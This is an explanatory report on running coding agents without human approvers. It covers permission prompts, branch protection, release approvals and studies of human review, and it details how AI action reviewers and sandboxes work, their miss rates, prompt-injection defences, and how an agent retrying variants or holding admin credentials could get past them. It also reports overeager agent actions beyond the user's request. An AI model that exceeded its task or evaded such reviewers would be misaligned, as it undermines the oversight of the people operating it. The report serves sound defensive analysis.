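# Running coding agents without a human approver: automated checks and the gaps they leave

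## Where people approve software changes, and what a headless agent removes

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out programming tasks described in ordinary language. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Earlier coding assistants suggested a few lines of code, which a programmer accepted or rejected. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot can write the code, create a separate branch for it and prepare the change for inclusion in the product, with varying amounts of human involvement, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners.

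Ordinarily, a programmer is at the screen while the agent works. The tool shows the programmer a permission prompt before the agent runs a command it isn't already allowed to run, or leaves the area it may work in. In a headless run, a script, schedule or event starts the agent, and nobody is at a screen to answer these prompts. An older Anthropic documentation page defines a headless run as running the agent from scripts and automation tools "without any interactive UI".

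The first uses tend to be modest. Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment*, a lesson for companies that want to use Claude Code in their release process, starts with tasks like diagnosing failed builds and drafting release notes. By the end of the lesson, the agent is releasing software and rolling it back when it causes problems. How much human approval this removes depends on where people gave it before.

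### From task to running software

Software teams keep their code in a repository, which records each version of every file. The team builds its product from the version called the main branch. A person or agent who wants to change the product first makes a separate branch, a line of work where edits don't affect anyone else's work, and saves the edits there in steps called commits.

The next step is the pull request, a set of proposed code changes that stays separate from the main code until a person or program merges it, making the changes part of the target branch. (GitLab calls it a merge request and Meta calls it a diff.) GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the page that each pull request gets, which contains a description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated tests, the changed lines, and a box at the bottom that shows what still blocks a merge.

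Opening a pull request usually starts automated jobs that build and test the software, which is called continuous integration (CI). A required check is a CI job that must pass before the pull request can merge. The repository's branch protection settings enforce required checks and approvals on a named branch. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a team switches each requirement on or off separately, so it can require two human approvals and no tests, or tests and no human approval. It can also have a pull request merge automatically once it has met every requirement. If the only requirements are tests, the merge then needs no human action.

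Merged code reaches users only when a release, or deployment, puts the new version on the machines that serve them. Teams often try the new version first on a private copy of the system, called staging. After the release, monitoring tracks measurements such as the share of requests that end in an error. If these get worse, the team can order a rollback, which returns the running system to its previous version.

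### Three approval steps

People can hold up a change at three points along this path, each with its own question.

At the action step, a person decides whether a command may run by answering a permission prompt. These prompts appear dozens of times in a long session, and each answer covers one command or one type of command. A headless run has no person to answer them, so the tool needs another way to decide. According to Claude Code's current documentation, also from Anthropic, the program refuses any action that would have raised a prompt unless a rule, script or automatic reviewer has already allowed it, and the run continues. A headless session also doesn't ask whether the user trusts the project folder, and it will run small programs configured inside that folder even if nobody has ever vouched for the folder. An option for unattended runs also prevents the agent from asking the user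 anything, including what the task meant.

Refusing every command that wasn't approved in advance is safe, but it often makes an agent useless. In *feat(agentic): run loop workers under bypass + per-role deny guardrails*, posted on Stanford University's code server, the developer xuwang explains that one project gave up this approach because its agents kept stalling whenever they needed a harmless command that nobody had thought to list. The project now skips the prompts and relies on a short list of forbidden actions for each agent. The agent that writes fixes may not overwrite shared history by force, and the agents that review, merge and report may not edit files with the editing tools.

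At the change step, an approver decides whether code may be merged into the main branch. They review the finished proposal when they choose and accept or reject it as a whole. GitHub can require a set number of approvals from people with write permission, or approval from the designated owner of the affected files. It can also cancel an approval if the code changes afterwards, so that nobody can merge new code under an earlier approval.

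At the release step, an approver decides whether the new version may reach users. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a list of up to six people or teams, any one of whom can let the waiting job proceed. A setting can bar whoever started a release from approving it. Until the release is approved, the job cannot read the passwords and keys it would need, which are stored for that environment. Outside monitoring or change-management services can also give the approval automatically.

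These controls sit in different systems, so removing the person from one leaves the others in place. Anthropic's deployment lesson relies on that separation. Its example agent runs headless, with no one to answer a prompt, but everything it writes arrives as a pull request behind branch protection. The agent may release freely in the development environment. On staging, an approved merge is enough to trigger a release. In production, a named release manager must authorise the release through a change ticket, and Anthropic's setup refuses the release if the program that checks for this authorisation fails to run. The agent may still roll production back without asking, because the company has approved that procedure in advance. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) also has separate controls for tool actions, merges and releases. Both companies sell the products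 they describe, so these pages are evidence of what customers can configure but provide little evidence of what customers do.

The reverse arrangement works too. A programmer can answer every permission prompt conscientiously while the repository merges the result unread.

By default, GitHub exempts administrators from branch protection and lets them force a release past its approvers, which weakens the separation. An agent with an administrator's credentials may therefore be able to bypass both steps, even though nobody decided to remove them.

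Many agent-written changes on public GitHub already have no recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks) and found no recorded review on 61% of them. Humans had reviewed about 16%, either alone or alongside an AI reviewer. The choice of projects explains part of the 61%. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the agents' went without review, against 35% of the humans'. A developer can also read a change carefully and merge it without recording a review.

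The trend is just as hard to interpret. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. But for 40% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues report that agents' changes get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether that developer is counted as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

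### What an approver supplies

Finding defects is the obvious contribution of human review. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code. But only 14% of the 570 comments they classified from real reviews concerned defects, and most of those were small logic errors. Their interviews suggest that review was partly failing at its main purpose and partly serving other purposes.

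An approver also checks the change against what was wanted, because code can run perfectly and still do something nobody asked for. This requires understanding the purpose of the change, which one of the senior developers at Microsoft called the hardest part of a review. Agents seem to make it harder. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers how their communication changes when an agent wrote the code. Of the 195 who gave a substantive answer, 38% described having to reconstruct missing intent or context, and 60% said they ask for proof that the code works, such as tests or a local run.

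An approval also records that someone with the authority to decide did so and can be asked about it later. Many organisations add separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that 29% of the same respondents wanted a named human to take responsibility for an agent's code. Interviews in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) suggest that when colleagues review their work, engineers feel they owe one another good code. When a model does the reviewing, they still feel responsible, but to their own professional standards. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) argues that tools can take over part of the evaluation but cannot bear responsibility for it, which leaves developers formally accountable for judgments they only partly made.

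Finally, a person who reads a change before approving it learns what the software now does and can repair it in an emergency. Only 8% of the Microsoft programmers gave passing on knowledge as their first reason for reviewing, and 9% gave team awareness, yet all but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought up learning unprompted. Managers valued the transparency, since nobody should be able to change the product in secret.

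Of the three steps, only the pull request involves all four of these contributions. A permission prompt shows one command, so the person answering can stop an obvious danger and provide authority but learns little about the code. By the time of the release, the code is usually settled, and the approver adds mainly authority and a sense of timing.

### One library update, twice

In an invented example, an online shop uses a library, a package of ready-made code from outside the company, to round and display prices. Every night an agent looks for a new version of the library and installs it. Tonight there is a new version, which renames a function and changes how the library rounds amounts exactly halfway between two cents. It used to round them up, but now it rounds them to the nearest even cent, so €10.125 becomes €10.12 instead of €10.13. The release notes mention both changes.

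In the first case, an engineer on the late shift watches every step of the update. The agent requests permission to run the install command. The command will download the library and run a setup script that comes with it, so she checks the package's name and publisher before she agrees. The agent then requests permission to read a file of server passwords. She refuses and tells it to use the public package server, which needs no password. The agent corrects the function name in three files and opens a pull request, and the required checks pass.

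In the morning a colleague reviews it. He reads the release notes, notices the new rounding rule and calls the accounts department, which wants the old rule kept. He adds a setting that keeps it and a test for €10.125. After another engineer approves the additions, the colleague merges the pull request. The release manager sees that a sale begins that evening and holds the new version until the following day. After it goes out, she watches errors and order totals for half an hour.

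The same update can run without a human approver. A schedule starts the agent at two in the morning. At the action step, either permission rules or an action reviewer allows the install command. The action reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks what the agent proposes. The command runs in a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, network addresses and commands within reach, so the setup script can contact only the package server. The password file is outside the boundary, so the agent's request for it fails, and the agent finds the public server by itself.

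At the change step, the same required checks run and pass. An AI reviewer reads the pull request and raises no objection. An auto-approval rule classes the update as low-risk, so software records the approval and the repository merges the update. At the release step, the new version goes first to 1% of shoppers, as a canary release. Monitoring software compares their error rate with everyone else's and would trigger a rollback if theirs rose. Anthropic's staging example works on the same principle, with a rollback when more than 1% of requests to any part of the system end in a server error. The shop's error rate stays flat, and by four o'clock every shopper has the new version.

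The new rounding rule has gone live too. None of the shop's tests used a price with half a cent in it. The pull request contained only a new version number and a renamed function, and nobody had given the AI reviewer the release notes. Monitoring for server errors doesn't catch a price that is one cent too low. The shop could add the missing test, give the reviewer the notes and monitor order totals, but first someone there has to find out that the rule has changed.

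## How much human approvers catch

In the shop example, the engineer on the late shift refused to let the agent read a password file. An automated check that replaces her as approver should do at least as well as people in her position usually do, and they seem to do badly on permission prompts. The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an action reviewer would replace most prompts by default on several Anthropic subscription plans.

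### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it was harmless, because only the text had changed.)

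The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's action reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other two numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
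| Action reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Action reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so the person added 0.6 percentage points.

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed. They would have stopped about 17 if they had caught these as often as they caught other dangerous commands. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the model missed were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

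Results like this are usually explained by approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after answering many harmless ones, but fatigue can't be the only cause here. Five out of six testers approved the command even when they were fresh. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Some of that decline may also be a selection effect, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start.

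The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate for any particular team. The testers had little to lose, whereas a developer who knows that a certain database holds the customers' orders has a reason to read a command that mentions it and knows enough to understand it. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated. Still, developers working on their own code would have to catch six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the reviewer.

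Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the result while switching its customers over. Its article describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, so a reader can't judge whether they were especially easy for its reviewer to catch. The experiment measured only one kind of error because every swapped command was dangerous. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A full comparison would also need the false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that each side blocks.

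Willison (2026), a programmer, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asks for independent confirmation of the same article's claim that auto mode withstands malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

An experiment by Yan, described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), gives some outside support to the finding about people. In it, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Yan compared approving each action, leaving the decision to a model, and writing policies in advance. The policies blocked the least overreach, which Salerno and colleagues call counter-intuitive. But a human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running.

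Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use. Anthropic also did not assign the modes at random, and people who prefer manual approval may do different work.

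### Prompts that people approve or switch off

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. When the agent presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%.

Most prompts concern routine commands that should be approved, so the 3% rejection rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users push back when the question is about what they want done, which they know better than anyone. But a user can reject a safe plan because they wanted something else, so the higher rate doesn't prove that users are vigilant.

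According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while more informative displays, such as summaries and previews of changed lines, come with plans and file edits. A raw command may not show the approver what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script, which looks like a routine installation step, though approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

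That study examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, often with a setting called "YOLO mode" that allows everything. Without automatic approval, users would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the command. Some reports fall into both groups. Because the study covers only failures, it can't show how often prompts prevented damage, but it does show that having a user in the loop didn't guarantee that anyone understood the command.

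Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's actions. The practitioners weigh the risk of an action, whether it fits the task, and where the agent is running, but they look less closely when they trust the agent or are short of time. The researchers advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

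Many users have already turned their approvals into permanent rules. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It found that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python. Because an interpreter will run any code the agent writes, allowing one is nearly as permissive as allowing any shell command. In addition, 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

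Nobody can refuse a command in those sessions, so the testers' 13.6% doesn't apply. For many users, the realistic alternative to an action reviewer is no check. Anthropic cites the experience of Gusto, a payroll company that adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

Some of this is a deliberate change in how people supervise. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and grant more freedom as they gain experience, according to an Anthropic usage study described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) notes from usage records that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still watching even though they answer fewer approval requests. A headless run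 removes both the approval requests and the chance to interrupt.

Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The experiment neither supports nor contradicts this advice. An engineer who knows the system, gets one question a week and expects it to matter may catch much more than a tester on their fortieth prompt, but nobody measured how much such an engineer catches.

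### Agents' pull requests in front of human reviewers

Developers may approve agents' actions without looking closely because they are saving their attention for the code. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, without aiming for a representative sample. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others. A team that reads every pull request can't assume that anyone has read the commands the agent ran to produce it, and some of what those commands do, such as reading a secret key, never shows up in the code.

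Even the code often gets little visible attention. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 61% of agent-written pull requests. Of the rest, AI alone reviewed 59%, humans alone 10%, and both together 31%. People don't seem to review code less often because an agent wrote it, however. In repositories that had both kinds of pull request, humans visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of those written by agents and 30.8% of those written by people.

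In these repositories, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Most of the other comments fell into a broad category for human review, but that category includes "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), so its size overstates how much evaluation took place.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they start with less trust in an AI-authored pull request, but the checks they reported were largely the same as for human work. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites research in which agents' code contained more redundancy than people's, yet reviewers felt better about approving it. Both findings can be true, since a reviewer can distrust agents in general and still readily accept a tidy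 change with passing tests.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked reviewers at a large multinational software company how their work had changed. They interviewed 24 developers who had heavy review loads or had used AI for review, and surveyed 2,590 others, about 9% of those invited. Among respondents who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, and 14% disagreed. That shift could be an improvement if software now catches the small mistakes. However, 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often, and 56% felt more drained by reviewing. One interviewee said of impatient colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

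Reviewers have also lost some of the clues that told them which changes to read closely. They used to read a change less closely if its author had a good record. Now they may not know how much of it the author wrote or even read. In the survey, 49% of respondents said that authors were more often unable to explain their changes, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone views their mail, which the team noticed only after the code was merged.

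### Three times the pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at one company as the volume rose. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The study uses the firm's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

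| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests approved without any comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and they approved most of the extra pull requests without comment.

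A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may not have opened the files. A study by He and colleagues counts such an approval as human review, while one by Duma and colleagues counts a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so the 68% at this company can't be compared with the low figures from public GitHub.

When people did review AI-authored changes, they weren't obviously less careful. After the mandate, these changes got about 9% more human comments than the same author's other changes of similar size in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The number of review rounds stayed the same, though Zhong and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations. The problem at the company was that few changes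 were reviewed this carefully. Its slowest careful reviews never returned to their earlier speed, and overall delays shrank only because more changes bypassed human reviewers. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and auto-approval.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but reviewers who used it had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't. This may be because developers with the most to review are the most likely to use AI.

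He et al. couldn't count the faults that reviewers missed, so they looked at what happened after merging. Reverts, changes that undo an earlier one, didn't become a larger share of pull requests. AI-authored changes were followed by bug fixes slightly more often than other changes, but their authors also added more new features, so they were probably busier. He et al. treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results could mean that AI reviewers made up for the missing human reviewers, or that the missing reviews had never caught much that would have led to a revert. The second explanation fits Bacchelli and Bird's finding at Microsoft, long before coding agents, that only about one review comment in seven concerned a defect. Reverts also don't capture faults that nobody has noticed, so the shop's wrong rounding rule could stay in place for months without showing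 up in the data.

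## Approving an agent's actions when nobody is present

The online shop's agent requests approval to run an install command at two in the morning, when nobody is there to answer. The tool can stop the run, refuse the action and let the agent carry on, allow everything, pass the request to an action reviewer, or hold the request until a person can look at it.

Each of these five outcomes has a drawback. A run that stops or waits for a person may leave the update unfinished in the morning. An agent that is refused a command has to work without it, and sometimes it can't. Allowing every action gets the work done with no check, while an action reviewer lets most of the work through but makes mistakes. The team's settings determine which outcome happens, and the default for a headless run can differ from the default when someone uses the same tool interactively.

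### Which option each tool takes

Claude Code's interactive sessions now start in auto mode, where its action reviewer decides most permission requests. A headless run starts in Manual mode unless someone chooses another, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*. As a result, it refuses any action that no rule or script has approved. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records the same difference, checked against version 2.1.322 on 12 November 2026. A developer who tries a task interactively and then schedules it as a headless run can therefore lose the reviewer without switching it off, and the scheduled run may refuse commands that worked in the interactive session.

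Other settings lead to other outcomes.

| Option | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action and carry on | Manual mode (the headless default) or `dontAsk` | Approval policy `never`, which leaves the sandbox's limits in force |
| Allow everything | `bypassPermissions`, with a few exceptions | Full Access |
| Ask an action reviewer | `auto` | Auto-review, with an approval policy such as `on-request` |
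| Stop the run | Possible after ten responses in a row without a verdict from the review service | Automatic after repeated denials |
| Hold the request | A script that forwards it to a person | A person can approve a recent denial for one retry |

Most of these set-ups involve no reviewer. A slightly older copy of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documentation recommends `dontAsk` for automated test jobs, with a list of permitted actions. Its example allows the project's test command and file reads. For fully unattended work it suggests `bypassPermissions`, but only inside a container or virtual machine, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. Rules that forbid an action still apply in that mode.

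According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex's reviewer receives only requests that would otherwise wait for a person. Under the `never` policy, the agent makes no such requests, so there is nothing to review. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex on a research task. It ran Claude Code with its permission checks off and Codex with the `never` policy, so neither agent had an action reviewer.

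If a team chooses auto mode but an administrator has turned it off or the model doesn't support it, Claude Code starts in Manual mode instead.

Holding a request until a person can review it requires some extra software. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, the engineer Kai Zhou wrote a script that sent each pending action to a small model. The model approved the routine actions, about 90% of the total, and the script forwarded anything sensitive to a person through Slack. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that Zhou shelved the project once auto mode became available. Claude Code itself holds a few requests briefly. If an agent in auto mode tries to delete something like the user's home directory, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal for two minutes. If nobody answers, it refuses the action so that an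 unattended session can continue.

### Auto mode, step by step

Auto mode puts each action through a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies decides.

Auto mode first checks an action against the user's rules. A deny rule blocks a matching action, and an allow rule usually lets it run. But auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit any code, such as a rule for every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands run without going to the reviewer. A narrow allow rule, such as one for the project's test command, still applies.

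The agent may read files and edit almost anything in the project folder without a review. Anthropic allows this so that routine coding doesn't have to wait for another model, and because a team can inspect the edits later in version control. The exceptions are a short list of protected files, including Git's internal folder, the scripts a terminal runs at startup, and Claude Code's own settings.

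At the shop, the engineer on the late shift refused to let the agent read the password file. But a headless agent in auto mode can read files without review, even outside the project folder, unless someone has turned on a setting that blocks this. A review would happen only if the agent then tried to do something with the passwords, such as sending them to another server. In the unattended version of the update, the sandbox kept the agent from reading the file.

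Most other actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the classifier's two-stage design in March 2026. In the fast stage, a model outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Allowed actions run. If the model blocks an action, a reasoning stage reviews the same material and works through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the fast stage, so the slower, more expensive reasoning is rarely needed.

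The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code withholds the agent's own messages because they could mislead the reviewer about what the user had agreed to. It also withholds command output and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions to take control of the agent (prompt injection). A separate program scans that material and warns the agent of any apparent prompt injection.

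This makes the reviewer harder to manipulate but leaves it with less information. If an agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. The reviewer did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request when Anthropic showed it everything. It had the fewest misses when it saw only the agent's actions, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

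The reviewer compares the action with a list of blocked categories, then a list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. By default, it blocks releasing to production, turning off CI checks, and merging a pull request that no human has approved. A pipeline without a human approver therefore needs either an explicit exception or another program to do the merging.

Early versions of auto mode blocked an agent from pushing code straight to the main branch, but auto mode now allows this by default. The reviewer still checks such a push for things like secrets, and branch protection still applies. In a repository without branch protection, the agent can put its work on the main branch without a pull request.

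When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and tries another approach. In an interactive session, auto mode pauses after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total and asks the user. Anthropic described these limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing for something the user wouldn't want. In March, a headless run ended when it reached the same limits. According to the current documentation, a headless run without a program to answer its prompts now continues past them, though the blocked action still doesn't run.

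Long jobs are more likely to finish this way, but a persistent agent gets more attempts to have a dangerous action approved. If the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions, Anthropic's figure for one set of real cases, an agent that tries five variations would get at least one through 61% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower. A team that wants a hard stop should build one into the script that starts the agent.

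### Codex reviews at the sandbox boundary

Codex relies more on the sandbox. In its default mode, the agent can read files, edit the project and run local commands, but it has no network access. When it needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, it requests approval. Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of a person, without changing the sandbox's limits.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the proportions with 10,000 agent actions from internal use at OpenAI, where they work.

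| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Reviewed and denied | 7 |

After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, which at night would mean waiting until morning for an answer. About 93% of the actions here had no review, but the proportions depend on the work and on where a team sets the boundary.

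The reviewer gets more material than Anthropic's. It can read command output and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. This makes it better able to tell where a job number came from, but also exposes it to any hostile text in the command output. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers could sometimes mislead it into approving a command.

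Codex also ends an agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews.

The reviewer is ineffective if the sandbox boundary is badly drawn. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code disables such rules in auto mode, whereas OpenAI advises users not to write them. If too many harmless actions need review, OpenAI's documentation recommends letting the agent use a specific folder or command without review.

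OpenAI's own engineers work under tighter limits. According to OpenAI (2026), administrators require them to use the sandbox, and a network policy allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The company also logs each approval decision alongside the user's request and the result, so its security team can reconstruct what an agent was doing.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a small model to review the agent's actions. The model can open and search the project's files before it decides, because a command to run a Python file can be safe or dangerous depending on what the file contains. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe how Cursor tested the model on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions, plus invented dangerous cases. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the model allowed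 a case six times and blocked it four times, they treated that as a sign of unclear instructions.

Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats in this mode include at least one interruption for the user. Gomes and McPeak don't give a false-negative rate, so a team can use these figures to estimate how often the agent will interrupt someone, but not how many dangerous actions the reviewer allows. The feature is also meant for agents in the desktop app, where a person is usually nearby.

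### The companies' own error rates

Anthropic tested the March 2026 version of auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, on three sets of actions.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the fast stage had caught. Anthropic accepts this because a reviewer that blocked one harmless call in twelve would make long runs very tiresome.

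The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from Anthropic employees' sessions in which someone had refused the action or flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The later experiment with paid testers can't establish the miss rate either, because it used obvious dangers that researchers had written.

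OpenAI published figures for Auto-review in April 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks in three categories: running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI included deletions and tampering, that figure fell to 90.2%, though the researchers often agreed that the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

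OpenAI also ran a harder test, on which the reviewer scored 96.1%. The reviewer got credit for a sequence of actions if it rejected any one of them. This is more lenient than requiring it to catch each dangerous action, because the reviewer has several chances and an early harmful action may have already run. OpenAI didn't publish sample sizes for any of these results, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals.

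The 9.7% and 17% figures don't show that Codex's reviewer is better. OpenAI wrote its cases, while Anthropic collected cases from real sessions, and each company chose what counted as overeager.

### Ten thousand reviewed calls

What these rates mean in use depends on how often an agent tries something dangerous. Suppose an action reviewer examines 10,000 calls, of which 20 are dangerous. With Anthropic's March error rates, the expected results are:

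| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | about 17 | about 40 |
| Allowed | about 3 | about 9,940 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 |

Only 17 of the 57 blocks, or 30%, stopped a dangerous call. The other 40 were false alarms. The reviewer wrongly blocks just one harmless call in 250, but harmless calls are far more common than dangerous ones. If only 2 of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, about one block in 25 would stop a dangerous call.

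The fast stage alone would miss one or two of the 20, but it would block about 850 harmless calls. Adding the reasoning stage, as Anthropic did, seems sensible, at least when a miss causes only minor, repairable harm. A company whose agent could delete its customer records might prefer to use the fast stage alone and accept the 850 blocked calls.

The false alarms do fairly little harm, since the agent can usually try something else. The misses are harder to deal with because they are hidden among the approved calls. Someone who reads all 57 denials in the morning will learn about the 17 real dangers, but would have to search 9,943 approved calls to find the 3 misses. Based on the interval for the false-negative rate, there could be anywhere from 2 to 6 misses.

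This arithmetic also makes denial counts hard to interpret. Gusto found a denial in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but the classifier would also deny some actions at a company whose agents never tried anything dangerous.

### What outside tests found

Anthropic brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, for a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic examples that had worked. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

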